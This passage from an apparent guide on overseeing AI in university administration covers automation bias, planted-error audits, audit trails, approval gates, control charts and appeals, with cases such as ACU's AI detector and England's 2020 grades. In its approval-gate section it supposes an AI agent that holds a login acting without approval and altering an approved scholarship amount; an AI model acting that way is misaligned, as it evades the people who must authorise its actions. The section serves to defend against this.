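Suppose that in one contract out of 50, reviewers now miss a serious problem they would have caught before. The AI then saves time overall only if resolving a missed problem takes the university less than 109/0.02 = 5,450 minutes, or about 91 hours. If reviewers now miss fewer problems than before, the AI is better on both time and accuracy.

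Portugal's government used AI to summarise grant applications of more than 50 pages each from small companies that wanted to expand abroad. Marques and colleagues used software to score how similar the AI's summaries were to those in the reviewers' evaluations, with 1 for a perfect match. The average score was 0.77 for 50 past applications that people had reviewed without AI, and 0.99 for 11 recent ones reviewed with AI. Marques and colleagues conclude that the tool helps reviewers to standardise their evaluations.

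The reviewers more likely copied the AI than agreed with it independently. Scores for shared wording also rose, from below 0.35 to above 0.9, which suggests that reviewers kept most of the AI's text. Two people who agree about a company's plans will still describe them in different words, as the reviewers and the AI did in the past applications.

Reviewers can reasonably keep the text if they have first checked it against the application. The similarity scores can't show whether they did, because a reviewer might leave a draft unchanged after finding it correct or after missing its errors. The programme could test this by planting errors in some drafts.

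### Ways to improve review

The most direct way to reduce automation bias is to have reviewers decide before they see the AI's answer. *Trusting the Tool* lists this among the methods that have reduced over-reliance in experiments. Some bias can remain, since the experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* recorded their own estimates first and still gave up 38 correct judgements. Deciding first also takes about as long as doing the work without AI, so an office may want to require it only for a random sample and for decisions where an error would do serious harm.

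A method that takes less work is to show reviewers the source first. A clerk checking Ana Silva's transcript would read the grade on the page before seeing the AI's value. There is less direct evidence for this method, but it makes checking easier, which tends to reduce deference to the AI. Given Beck and colleagues' findings, the screen should also make correcting a value as easy as approving it.

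For longer texts, the AI can link each claim to its evidence. Varapaev, Chetvergov and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, built such a system for a foundation that funds nonprofits. It divides the foundation's grading guide into 228 checks, such as whether the budget fits the planned activities. For each check, the AI records a judgement and the evidence for it. The reviewer can then reject a claim, correct the evidence or change the score.

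The researchers first compared SAGE's scores for 35 applications with 105 reviews that people had written before SAGE existed. Agreement was only fair, with a kappa of 0.29. (This version of kappa counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones.) The foundation's reviewers then read SAGE's drafts and scored the same applications again. This time kappa was 0.58. The first figure is for total scores and the second for separate criteria, but agreement also rose on each of the four criteria that applied to every application in the first round:

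| Criterion | Kappa with earlier, independent reviews | Kappa with reviewers who had read the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Justification of the project | 0.42 | 0.55 |
| Logical consistency | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| Focus on results | 0.34 | 0.67 |
| Budget | 0.29 | 0.49 |

The drafts may have helped reviewers find evidence they had overlooked, or reviewers may have moved their scores towards the AI's. Varapaev and colleagues acknowledge that seeing the drafts may have influenced the scores. That possible influence also weakens their comparison with a simpler AI system, which reached a kappa of only 0.33, because the reviewers had read SAGE's drafts before scoring but not the other system's.

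According to software that matched claims with comments, the reviewers disputed 19% of SAGE's 1,584 claims, confirmed 51% and did not address the other 30%. Reviewers therefore seem able to read critically when claims come with links to evidence. To learn whether the links help people find errors, researchers would have to give SAGE to some reviewers at random and plant the same errors in everyone's drafts.

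The case for workload limits rests more on arithmetic than on experiments. If it takes six minutes to compare a transcript with the AI's table, someone who reviews for six hours a day can check 60. If a manager assigns 200, the reviewer has less than two minutes for each, even if a rule requires staff to review every transcript. The office can hire more reviewers, send them fewer transcripts or accept that they will skim.

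A second reader can find errors that the first one missed. If each catches 60% of errors independently, together they catch 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 84%. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had AI systems look for them. The best system found 71, while all the systems together found 93. A second human reader will add less if they see the first reader's approval, or if both start from the AI's answer.

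Reviewers also need to learn how well they are doing. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study complained that they got no feedback on their own performance or the AI's performance, and asked for clearer guidance on when to overrule the AI. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their performance and possible biases.

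### Measuring what reviewers catch

An office can get such data by planting errors. Suppose it puts 50 known errors among a week's outputs and the reviewers catch 35 of them, or 70%. In the same week they catch 28 real errors. If they catch real errors at the same rate, then

real errors = 28 / 0.70 = 40

and they missed about 12. The estimate is rough, because 35 out of 50 is compatible with a true catch rate from about 55% to 82%. The number of missed errors could therefore be anywhere from about 6 to 23.

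The calculation assumes that planted errors are as hard to find as real ones. If reviewers catch 70% of the planted errors but only 50% of the real ones, there were 56 real errors and they missed 28. The office should therefore plant copies of errors found in its own records, including each important kind. In Litvak's test, all seven errors that no system found were omissions. An office that planted only wrong digits would not learn how well its reviewers notice a missing course.

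Planting errors may also make reviewers more alert than usual. If 4,000 outputs contain 40 real errors, adding 50 more raises the error rate from 1% to about 2.2%. Planting five a week for ten weeks would disturb the work less. The office should also record how many correct outputs reviewers change, since a reviewer who objects to everything would catch every planted error.

A planted error must never reach a real record. The safest method is to plant errors in copies of old cases, with invented names and student numbers, and show them in the normal review screen without connecting them to the live database. If the office has to use current cases, software should hold each one after the review and restore the true value before letting it continue. Until then, the software should also block any letter or email about the case.

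Someone who doesn't review the cases should keep a list of the planted errors and confirm at the end of the test that all 50 have been removed, including those that reviewers missed. The office should not plant errors in cases with a deadline so close that the delay could harm a student. It should tell staff in advance that it runs such tests, but not when. It should use the results to improve the process, not to punish individuals, because reviewers who fear punishment may flag far too much.

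Another method needs no planted errors. Two people review the same outputs separately, and the office estimates the total from the overlap, as with the two searches for papers on gaze. If one finds 30 errors, the other finds 24, and 18 are the same, then

total errors = 30 × 24 / 18 = 40

The second reader found 24 errors, including 18 of the 30 that the first reader found. This suggests that the second reader catches about 60% of errors, which puts the total at about 40. Together they found 36 different errors (30 + 24 − 18), so about four remain. Allowing for chance, the total is probably between 36 and 45. The two reviewers in Chicago rejected 51 and 73 findings, with 31 in common. If all their rejections were right, the same formula gives about 27 bad findings that both reviewers missed.

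This method assumes that the readers work independently, that the errors they report are real, and that all errors are about equally easy to find. If both readers check the AI's table of grades without opening the transcripts, and 20 further errors are visible only in the transcripts, the formula will still give 40, although the true total is 60. At least one reader should therefore work from the original documents.

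## Approvals, records and audits

A careful review does little good if the system then sends a different letter from the one reviewed, or if nobody can work out two years later why a student got the wrong credits. Offices use approval gates to stop unapproved actions and audit trails to reconstruct what happened.

### What to store

An output is traceable if someone can tell from stored records how the system produced it, who checked it and who approved it. Those records are its audit trail.

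Suppose Ana Silva learns in her final year that she is 15 credits short, because the university recorded her 45 quarter credits as semester credits. The registrar wants to find out what went wrong and which other students have the same error. For that, the office needs these records:

| Record | What it shows in Ana's case |
|---|---|
| The scanned pages, as they arrived | Whether the transcript mentioned quarters |
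| The passage behind each value | Where the AI found the 45 |
| The AI's original output | Whether the AI or a later step made the mistake |
| Model version, settings and full prompt | Which other transcripts went through the same setup |
| Version of the conversion rule | Whether the software applied the right rule for that date |
| Checks run, with their results | Whether any software raised a warning |
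| What the reviewer saw and changed | Whether the reviewer could have noticed |
| Who approved the credits, and when | Who can explain the decision |
| What the system wrote to the student record | Whether it matches what the reviewer approved |

Universities have to store the prompt word for word. Priest (2025) reports in *Texas universities deploy AI tools to review and rewrite how some courses* that a Texas A&M University System official asked an AI tool how many courses at one university discussed feminism. She got a different number each time she reworded the question. If the university had kept only one of those numbers, nobody could later tell which question it answered.

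The office also has to keep the original output, because the supplier may later withdraw the model, and even the same model may not reproduce it.

### Evidence of what someone approved

A log entry such as "J. Smith approved, 2:14 pm" proves only that someone clicked a button. Suppose Smith approves a letter offering a student a $12,000 scholarship. An AI agent then rewrites the letter to correct the address and changes the amount to $21,000. The log entry is still accurate, but the university has promised $9,000 more than Smith approved.

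To prevent this, the office can store a hash of the approved letter, a short string that software calculates from a file's contents. Changing even one character produces a different hash, so software can check that the letter about to go out is the one Smith approved. The hash doesn't reveal the letter's text, so the office must keep the letter too. It should also keep whatever else was on Smith's screen, because her approval is weaker evidence if she saw only the AI's summary of the application than if she read the application itself.

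Auditors look for evidence that staff checked the work, even when they have no reason to doubt it. The University of Texas System Audit Office's *Wire Transfer Audit Report* (2026) gives an example from outside AI. Finance staff had periodically reviewed who had access to the system's bank accounts, but had not consistently kept proof of these reviews. The auditors reported this as a weakness, and the finance office agreed to keep signed records. A registrar who tells auditors that staff check every AI-read transcript should expect them to ask for proof.

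### How long to keep it

A full audit trail is also another copy of people's transcripts, essays and birth dates that someone can steal. IDM's *Cyber Attacks Plague NSW Universities Auditor-General finds* reports that attacks on one university in New South Wales between 2023 and 2025 led to breaches affecting up to 10,000 people.

Deleting records has a cost too, as the researchers who wanted the REF's scores for individual papers discovered.

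According to IDM's *NSW Agencies Cannot Say What AI They Run*, a New South Wales government system that detects drivers without seatbelts promptly deletes images that show no offence, and crops and pixelates those that people will see. This protects drivers' privacy, but nobody can count the offences the software missed once the images are gone. A university would likewise be unable to find unnoticed errors if it deleted the evidence for every output that passed without review. It could instead keep a random sample for a few months, measure the error rate and then delete the sample.

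How long the office should keep records depends on the decision. Ana's credits matter until she graduates, so the office should keep her transcript and the AI's output at least that long. It can delete a rejected applicant's documents once the time for appeals and legal claims has passed, and keep only the decision, the versions used and the approver's name.

Universities already have schedules that set how long to keep records. In Ontario Tech University's schedule, *STU-0800 Audit Reports and Institution Responses* makes the registrar's office responsible for audit reports, requires that they be kept permanently and states that they contain no personal information. AI audit trails contain a lot of personal information, so they need a separate entry with a much shorter retention period.

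### Approval gates

An approval gate stops a workflow until an authorised person approves the next step. Universities need gates most before actions that are hard to undo. A bank may not be able to recover a payment, and a student who has read an offer letter may turn down other universities because of it. Staff can reverse a change to a student record, but by then the student may have registered for the wrong courses.

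A rule that requires approval does not by itself prevent unapproved payments. University of Texas System policy requires at least two people for every electronic payment, and the online portal at one of the System's banks enforces this. Another bank's software did not. University Lands, a unit with accounts for mineral transactions, had only one authorised user for payments from its accounts there, and nobody else had to approve them.

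AI agents make unenforced rules riskier. Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026) point out in *Guarded Commits* that before agents, the person who approved an action usually also held the login used to carry it out. With an agent, a person may approve on one screen while the agent holds the login, so the agent can act without approval.

Their remedy, the guarded commit, takes the password away from the agent. In the case of Smith's scholarship letter, it would work like this:

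1. When the case starts, software records which version of the scholarship policy applies and which earlier decisions are on file. Nobody can change these partway through.
2. The agent drafts the letter. Software collects the evidence that the policy requires, such as the application and the award rules, into a fixed snapshot.
3. Smith reads the snapshot and approves, edits or rejects the letter. Her decision goes into a ledger to which software can add entries but from which it cannot remove them. The entry includes the hash of the letter, the policy version and the snapshot. If Smith edits the letter, the ledger holds separate hashes for the old version, the change and the new version.
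4. A small program called the adapter, which alone has the password for sending letters, compares the ledger with the letter it is about to send.

The adapter sends the letter only if four conditions hold. The case must have passed through the approval required for its type, so approval of a $500 book grant would not count for a $12,000 scholarship. The decision must rest on the policy version and earlier decisions recorded at the start. The letter must be exactly the one that Smith approved, which would have blocked the $21,000 version. Finally, if software reuses an earlier approval or approves a case by rule, it must show that the reuse or the rule was valid for this case and add a new entry to the ledger.

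If the connection fails while the adapter is sending a payment, the adapter may not receive a response showing whether the money went out. It therefore gives each payment an identifier, so that the bank can recognise a second request as a repeat. This works only if the bank's system checks the identifier.

### What the tests of guarded commits show

Bindschaedler and colleagues have not tested the design in a working office or compared it with an ordinary approval system. They first tested the program that checks whether a workflow has the required gates, using 999 artificial workflow plans. Some plans had a missing gate, a gate of the wrong type or a gate on only some of the paths. The program accepted every sound plan and rejected every faulty one. This confirms that it recognises the three faults the researchers had in mind, but an agent might still find another way round the gates.

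The researchers then reconstructed ledger entries from 271,035 past decisions in public data on code changes, Wikipedia translations and writing suggestions. In all 252,386 cases where the data included the approved item, the stored copy had the right hash, which shows that keeping such records is feasible. The data contained no proof of the reviewers' authority, so they could test that part of the design only with invented credentials.

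The translation data also showed why the ledger should record how each approval was made. The researchers simulated a rule that skipped human review for short, supposedly low-risk passages. It avoided another 8.2% of all reviews, but the human translator had changed the machine's text in about 63% of the passages it skipped. Because the ledger recorded which rule had approved each passage, the researchers could trace these disagreements to that rule. Many of the changes may have been stylistic, so 63% is not an error rate, but an office that finds a similar figure should suspend the rule and examine the cases.

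The design has limits that more testing would not remove. It guarantees that Smith approved this letter under this policy, but not that she was right to approve it. Someone who controls the adapter or the ledger can defeat it. It also allows only one approver per gate, so it would have to be extended to handle the Texas rule for payments.

### How often people build gates

Tang, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows*, studied n8n, a program in which people automate tasks by connecting apps and AI models in a diagram. They examined 6,003 public workflow files that use language models:

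| Route from the model to an outside action | Workflows | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Through automatic logic or checks | 2,509 | 41.8% |
| Direct | 1,592 | 26.5% |
| Through a person | 167 | 2.8% |
| No route found | 1,363 | 22.7% |
| Model could not be traced | 372 | 6.2% |

Only 2.8% of the workflows placed a person between the model and an action, such as sending an email or updating a database. Among the 4,268 workflows in which the researchers found a path from the model to an action, the share was 3.9%.

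These figures are weak evidence about universities. Many public files are tutorials or templates, and people who adapt them for real work may add approvals. The files also don't show whether anyone runs them, or whether a person approves the result later in a separate finance or student system.

The counting method could understate or overstate human control. Tang and colleagues counted only explicit approval steps, so a workflow that saves an email as a draft for someone to send might count as having no human control. But they also counted a workflow as controlled by a person if only one of its routes included an approval. Even so, the study suggests that an employee who copies a public template will usually have to add an approval step.

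One template in the study requests approval by email or chat before publishing AI-written text, and refers the request to a manager if nobody answers. A university's approval steps need a similar rule because reviewers go on holiday, and a system that treats silence as consent would let work through unreviewed while they are away.

Another template reads scanned invoices, checks for duplicates, compares the results with a database and refers ambiguous cases to a person. Tang and colleagues note that these checks mainly catch malformed, duplicate or inconsistent data. If the AI misreads $1,300 as $1,800 on a new invoice, the error may go unnoticed.

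### Testing after every change

An approval covers an AI system as it was on the day of the decision, but these systems change often. UC San Diego's *TritonGPT Release Notes* record that the university's AI assistant moved from the Llama 2 model to Llama 3 in April 2024. The university's *Release notes* show that in 2025 the assistant got another default model and new software for turning text into numbers, which the university credits with more accurate answers. Even when accuracy improves across a campus, it can fall for one office's documents.

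Change control means that nobody alters a working system without recording, testing and approving the change. The main tool is a fixed test set, a collection of past cases with reference answers that staff have checked. The office runs it again whenever one of the following changes:

- the model or its settings
- the prompt
- the form or document layout, after adding examples of the new one
- the policy, after correcting the reference answers that it affects

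The office should compare the old and new models' results case by case, because a model that makes fewer errors overall can still make new ones. Suppose the old model gets 10 of 500 test cases wrong, and the new one fixes nine of those errors but makes seven new ones, for a total of eight. If all seven involve repeated courses, the office should solve that problem before it switches. As in an acceptance test, it should also run the old model twice. Whoever writes the prompts should not see the test cases, or they may end up with prompts that work well only on those cases.

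A fixed test set cannot reveal changes in the documents that arrive, such as a new transcript layout at a large college. Nor can it help if the supplier updates the model without telling anyone. To notice this kind of drift, the office has to monitor its live work. Factories have long used a control chart for this purpose. It plots a rate week by week between two limits, which the rate will rarely cross by chance:

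limits = p ± 3 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here p is the usual rate and n is the number of cases checked each week.

Suppose a registrar's office rechecks 400 random fields every week after review and usually finds 2% of them wrong. Its reviewers see 1,000 AI suggestions a week and usually change 10% of them. The limits are then 0% to 4.1% for errors and 7.2% to 12.8% for overrides. (The formula gives a lower limit below zero for errors, so the office uses zero.)

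| Week | Errors in 400 fields | Overrides in 1,000 suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 (1.8%) | 104 (10.4%) |
| 2 | 9 (2.3%) | 97 (9.7%) |
| 3 (supplier updates the model) | 14 (3.5%) | 81 (8.1%) |
| 4 | 18 (4.5%) | 66 (6.6%) |

In week 4, both rates are outside their limits. Reviewers are overriding less, but more errors are reaching student records, so reviewers are probably accepting wrong values that they would have caught before, perhaps because the new model's mistakes look more plausible. If the office had charted only overrides, it might have concluded that the new model needed less correction. The office should return to the old model if it can, and recheck the fields entered in the records since the update.

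The chart detects large changes quickly and small ones slowly. With a steady error rate of 2%, it would give a false alarm about once every 300 weeks. If the rate rose to 5%, the chart would have a 78% chance of detecting the rise in the first week. If it rose only to 3%, the chance would be about 10% a week, and detection would take ten weeks on average. The office can shorten this wait by checking more fields, or by also investigating when the rate stays above its usual level for eight weeks in a row.

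### Who answers for what

Someone has to monitor an AI system's results and have the power to stop it. MIT's *Report of the Working Group on Artificial Intelligence in Administration and Operations* (2025) recommends that an MIT employee be accountable for the outputs of every AI system used in administration. In the group's view, an office may delegate work to AI but remains responsible for it. Labelling a text as AI-generated does not remove that responsibility.

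The group also sets out how much checking the responsible person must arrange. Staff should not use AI at all where even a small chance of error would be unacceptable. A person should check every output that is a draft or informs a decision. AI may work without supervision only if rigorous testing has shown that errors are unlikely, someone has planned for the consequences of any errors, and users know that no person wrote the content. Someone who checks every output may still not notice that the AI has plagiarised a web page.

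The person named as responsible for an AI system should be able to change the reviewers' workload, reject an update or switch the system off. Naming someone without these powers gives little protection. Green's warning about human oversight applies here, since a clerk who reviews 200 transcripts a day could be blamed for a system that a manager chose.

The University of Toronto group would have the heads of functions such as finance and human resources write the rules for AI in their own areas, with set checkpoints for monitoring. They know the work best, but they may also be reluctant to report that a system they chose is failing. That is a reason to divide the duties:

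| Who | What they answer for |
|---|---|
| Office that owns the process | Accuracy of the outputs, time for review, the test set and correction of errors |
| Governance body | Which systems the university may use, for what and on what conditions |
| IT and purchasing | Access rights, records of versions, and contracts that require notice of updates |
| Internal audit | Whether the others have done their part, and whether a sample of outputs is right |

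Internal auditors should not approve AI systems or design the checks, because they would later have to audit their own decisions.

Many universities have yet to assign these duties. IDM reports that in 2024 only four of the ten public universities in New South Wales had an overall owner for AI, and only four gave guidance on testing products before and after introducing them. The NSW Auditor-General's *Universities 2025* found that a year later, eight of the ten had a register of their AI systems or were building one, up from six. But three still had no AI policy, and only two had purchasing guidance that covered AI.

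### An audit in Houston

*Artificial Intelligence Governance*, a June 2026 internal audit at UTHealth Houston, shows that such duties can lapse even at an institution that has assigned them. UTHealth Houston is a health university in the University of Texas System. Its auditors examined 15 software purchases of more than $100,000 from January and February 2026. For seven of them, nobody had assessed whether the software was among the AI systems that Texas law subjects to heightened scrutiny.

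The audit shows that the university couldn't have known whether risky systems were going unchecked, because the people responsible for each system were supposed to request the assessment and nothing happened if they didn't. The audit does not state how many of the seven products contained AI, so it doesn't show that all seven were risky.

Management promised to add a question about AI to every software purchase request. If the answer is yes, the security office will get a notice to assess the software. This is better than relying on people to remember, but the plan doesn't say that the purchase must wait for the assessment, so buyers may still complete a purchase before the assessment is done. The plan also depends on the buyer knowing whether the software contains AI. Six of the seven unassessed purchases were renewals, and a supplier may have added AI since the original purchase. In New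 South Wales, nine of the ten universities used AI features built into software they already had.

The auditors also learned that the AI governance committee no longer approved AI systems, although university policy required it to approve all of them. They recommended changing the policy to match the practice. That would end the violation but would not by itself establish who should approve systems instead. Management plans to finish the new policy by January 2027. It has also named a responsible person and set a date for each of its other promises.

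The auditors rated the missing assessments a high risk but judged governance adequate overall. They looked at meetings, contracts, assessments and policies, but did not test whether any AI system's outputs were correct. A university could therefore pass the same audit even if its software misread one transcript in ten.

### Audits that test the outputs

Very few published audits, if any, seem to test the accuracy of universities' AI outputs. The New South Wales audit also dealt with governance, and much of its information on AI came from the universities themselves. The U.T. System Board of Regents' *Audit, Compliance, and Risk Management Committee Agenda Book* (2026) lists AI among common audit topics under governance structures and risk management. UC San Diego has published an accuracy figure for its transcript matching, but the figure comes from the university's own validation, not an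 independent audit.

Outside universities, the Auditor General of Ontario examined a vendor's test reports for a facial recognition system, and the City of Fort Worth's *Artificial Intelligence Audit* (2026) included a review of materials that staff had made with AI.

University auditors test the accuracy of ordinary records. Virginia State University's *Cash Receipts and Operations Audit* found that every item it tested was correct in the university's main database, although offices followed the procedures inconsistently. The Texas auditors tested 31 payments and found that all were properly supported and recorded, even though some accounts had only one authorised user. Records can be right when controls are weak, or wrong when controls are strong, so an audit has to test both.

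An audit of enrolment data shows how auditors could check AI's work. American universities must report changes in students' enrolment to the federal student loan database. ProcurementExpress' *Finding 537444 (2024-001)* reproduces the results for one university, where auditors compared the reports for 40 students with the university's own records. Six students had a wrong date and four had a wrong status in part of the federal record. For 11 students, the entries did not follow the federal guidance on dates. The auditors tested separately whether the entries matched the university's records and whether they followed the guidance.

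Auditors could do the same with transcripts that an AI has read. They would draw a random sample from all student records, including those that no reviewer saw. They would read the original pages without looking at the AI's values, then compare their readings with those values. For each error, they would follow the audit trail to see which check had failed. A sample of forty records is enough to expose a widespread problem but not a rare one.

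Auditors also need to check whether anyone fixed the problems they found. The University of Texas System Audit Office verifies fixes itself only for findings it rates as high or priority. For medium and low findings, it accepts a written statement from the department. It rated the missing second approver at University Lands as medium.

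## Explanation, correction and appeal for the people affected

Tests, planted errors and audits all depend on the institution wanting to find its mistakes. The people affected by an output have a stronger motive to find them, and they often know things that the office doesn't. For example, Ana Silva knows that her old college runs on quarters, which the registrar's office may not have noticed.

A decision is contestable if the person it affects can get it changed when it is wrong. Contestability has four parts:

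1. The person learns that AI was involved.
2. The person gets reasons specific enough to dispute.
3. The person can reach someone with the power to change the result.
4. The correction reaches every system that copied the error.

Suppose the university rejects Ana because of the speck that lowered her average to 2.98. A letter stating that she "does not meet the academic requirements" gives her nothing specific to dispute. If the letter includes the table of grades that the AI extracted, she can quickly spot the wrong one. Help desk staff who can only read the same table back to her can't fix the error, so she needs to reach someone who can. And if the scholarship office copied the 2.98 last week, correcting it only in the admissions system will get her a place without the scholarship.

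Transparency covers only the first part, or at most the first two. Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026), a law firm's commentary on European labelling rules, points out that people can learn from a label how a text was made, but not whether it is true or what to do if it is wrong. Internal review is also different, because the university starts it and Ana has no say in it.

The best explanation for a value copied from a document is the passage it came from. Judgements are harder to explain. If a model rates an essay 7 out of 12, its explanation, like its stated confidence, may have little to do with how it reached that rating. A person willing to defend the rating should therefore give the reasons.

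### Appeals as evidence of error

A successful appeal usually reveals an error that every earlier check missed. But people appeal only when they notice a result that hurts them, so appeals are a biased sample of a system's errors.

Suppose software evaluates transfer credit for 2,000 students and gets 100 of them wrong, giving 50 too little credit and 50 too much. Of the 50 who got too little, 20 notice and 10 appeal successfully. The office has then found a tenth of the errors, all of them cases of too little credit. A manager who looked only at appeals would conclude that the software was too strict and might make it more lenient, which would add to the 50 students with too much credit. Those students may later fail a course they aren't prepared for.

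When a rejection comes without an explanation, an error behind it can go unnoticed even though it badly hurts the person rejected. An applicant who receives a one-line refusal can't tell whether a committee preferred other applicants or software misread a transcript. People with time, confidence and good advice are also more likely to appeal, so the errors an office hears about may be mostly those that affect better-connected students.

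The number of appeals depends on both the number of errors and how easy it is to appeal. If a university adds three pages to its appeal form, appeals will probably fall while the errors remain. This is another reason for caution about the fall in appeals after Portugal's government began using AI to check claims. The share of appeals that succeed isn't an error rate either. If 200 of 10,000 students appeal and 60 win, the software made at least 60 errors, but nobody knows how many it made among the other 9,800.

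Offices can use each successful appeal to look for the same error in other students' records. If Ana's appeal shows that the software overlooked the word "quarter", staff can use the audit trail to find and recheck her college's other transcripts without waiting for complaints. Staff will also find students who got too much credit, and the university will have to decide whether to take it back from someone who has already planned a degree around it.

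The office can also make errors easier to notice by sending each applicant the extracted grades and asking for corrections before anyone decides on the application. Few applicants will report an error in their favour, so the office still needs to check random samples of the grades.

### AI detection at Australian Catholic University

Some universities have used AI to accuse students of using AI. Turnitin, which checks students' work for plagiarism, added a detector in 2023 that estimates how much of a text AI wrote. Bergin (2025), in *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat*, reported for the Australian broadcaster ABC on such accusations at Australian Catholic University (ACU).

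Australian Catholic University emailed a nursing student called Madeleine, accusing her of using AI in an assignment, and took six months to clear her. During that time she applied for graduate jobs with a transcript marked "results withheld", which she believes contributed to her missing out on a job. Clearing her corrected the university's record but could not change what employers had already seen.

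A paramedic student learned that the detector attributed 84% of an essay to AI. When the student asked for further evidence, ACU sent the same essay without the highlighting. The student was told the conclusion but not the reasons for it, so could not contest them. Officers also asked students for handwritten notes and internet search histories to show that they had not used AI, which put the burden of proof on the accused. ACU told the ABC that it no longer does this.

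According to internal documents seen by the ABC, ACU registered nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI. Tania Broadley, a deputy vice-chancellor, called these figures "substantially overstated". She said ACU had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals after investigation, and about half of the confirmed breaches involved AI. She would not comment on how many students ACU had wrongly accused.

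These figures are hard to reconcile. If 90% of 6,000 referrals concerned AI, only about 600 concerned anything else. If those 600 produced half of the confirmed breaches, there were at most 1,200 confirmed breaches. But if a quarter of the 6,000 referrals were dismissed, 4,500 remain, so at least 3,300 would have led to neither a dismissal nor a confirmed breach. Either the totals are too high, as Broadley says, or many accusations lapsed, stayed open or ended in some other way. Nobody can calculate the detector's error rate from such figures, and the outcome of a case doesn't prove whether the student was guilty.

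Broadley said that ACU immediately dismissed any case that rested on the detector alone, but Bergin cites emails and documents indicating that ACU regularly relied on nothing else. ACU's written advice to staff, *Identifying AI use in misconduct cases*, told them to use the detector with caution and to provide supporting evidence. Turnitin also warns against using a report as the sole basis for action against a student. A rule against relying on the detector alone does little for a student if the university applies it only at the end of a long investigation.

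Even a fairly accurate detector of AI writing can flag many innocent students. Suppose that AI wrote 500 of 10,000 essays, and that the detector flags 80% of those and 1% of the honest ones. It will flag 400 essays correctly and 95 wrongly, so almost one flagged student in five is innocent. These students can't appeal by pointing to a page that the software misread, because no document shows who wrote an essay. An earlier draft or a conversation about the work would be better evidence than the detector's score.

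Australian Catholic University (2025) announced in March 2025 that it would pilot turning the detector off. By then, according to Bergin, the university had known of problems with the tool for more than a year. Broadley acknowledged that investigations "were not always as timely as they should have been" and expressed regret for the effect on some students. She also said that the process had improved significantly.

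A detector's report can leave students having to explain why their writing looks AI-generated. UMSU, the University of Melbourne's student union, describes a student who was asked only that at a hearing. The university dropped the allegation the following week. An investigation can do harm even when it reaches the right result. Curtis and White (2026) found severe distress among students who had been investigated (*New research shows students experience extreme anxiety when accused of academic misconduct*).

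### England's exam grades in 2020

The dispute at ACU was about whether individual outputs were right. In England in 2020, the public objected to the rules themselves, which the outputs mostly followed. The English case involved ordinary statistics rather than a language model, but it remains the best-known failure of an appeal system for automated results in education.

The pandemic had forced the government to cancel A-levels, the exams that decide most university places. Schools sent in a grade for each student and ranked the students in each subject. Ofqual, the exam regulator, expected teachers to be generous, so it standardised the results. For each subject at each school, its model took the grades of the previous three years and adjusted them for how well the new students had done in earlier exams. This gave the number of students who should get each grade, and the model then assigned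 the grades in the order of the teachers' ranking.

If, after the adjustment, the model expected 10% of a class of 20 to fail, the two students ranked lowest would fail, even if their teachers had given both a C. Very small classes had too little history, so the model used the teachers' grades, which tended to be higher. This helped private schools, where small classes are more common.

On 13 August, about 39% of A-level grades in England came out below the teachers' grades. A student who failed as a result could find no error to appeal against, because the school's history was accurate, the ranking was the teachers' own and the software had applied the formula correctly. Only the school could appeal, mainly on the grounds that someone had used the wrong data or procedure, and it could not argue that a student deserved a better grade. The government promised to let schools appeal using mock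 exam results. Ofqual published rules for this on 15 August and withdrew them the same evening. Two days later it abandoned the model and gave every student the higher of the teachers' grade and the model's grade.

The remedy introduced new errors. The share of A-level grades at A or A* rose to about 38%, from about 25% the year before, and students don't appeal against grades that are too high. The correction also came too late for some students. UCAS, the national admissions service, counted about 15,000 who now had the grades for the first-choice university that had rejected them. Some courses were already full, so universities offered places for the following year.

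An appeal process limited to whether staff followed the rules can't correct a bad rule. A university that scores applicants or allocates credit by formula therefore also needs a way for people to challenge the formula itself, preferably before it produces any results.

### What the EU's AI Act covers

The European Union's AI Act puts its main duties on uses that it classes as high-risk, including several in education and employment. A listed use is exempt if the system performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, improves work that a person has finished, or looks for patterns in past decisions. The exemption never applies if the system profiles people. The European Commission's *Education and vocational training* and the European Commission's *Employment* give examples:

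| Area | High-risk | Exempt or outside the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Admissions | Evaluating applications to determine eligibility | Extracting data from transcripts; chatbots with general information |
| Student aid | Assessing eligibility for a scholarship | – |
| Teaching | Proposing grades; choosing a student's course level | Calculating a grade average; checking coursework for plagiarism |
| Exams | Watching for cheating during a test | Checking identity; confirming a suspicion that a supervisor already has |
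| Hiring | Ranking candidates; risk scores from background checks | Organising CVs; checking credentials in an official register |

The Commission exempts data extraction because it sees no relevant effect on the decision, but Ana's misread grade shows that extraction can affect it. Under this exemption, most of the AI that universities use on transcripts would fall outside the high-risk rules. A chatbot that gives her the wrong deadline would also fall outside them. So, probably, would ACU's detector if it had been used in Europe, because the Commission excludes plagiarism checks on work that students do unsupervised. A system that converts an applicant's grades and also summarizes the file is harder to classify, because it could be either preparing the file or evaluating the applicant.

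The European Commission looks beyond formal safeguards. One of its high-risk examples is a system that assigns teachers and other civil servants to posts. People can appeal, but in practice the administration relies on the system's list. These examples are guidance rather than law, and the Commission's fuller *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) went out for consultation in May 2026.

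The European Commission's *Article 26* says that universities using a high-risk system will have to assign competent people to oversee it, keep its logs for at least six months and tell people when it helps to make decisions about them. Experiments on automation bias suggest that overseers may miss errors. Six months is too short for many academic records, since Madeleine's case took that long to resolve. The Act requires a period suited to the system's purpose, so a registrar should treat six months as a minimum.

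These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for education and employment because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. By October 2026 only one of the standards had appeared, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). The new date applies even if the other standards aren't ready, and Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to plan on another delay.

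The duties will apply to systems already on the market before December 2027 only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private university with an admissions system from before December 2027 could therefore keep using it unchanged indefinitely without meeting the duties. Whether a public university counts as a public authority may depend on its legal status.

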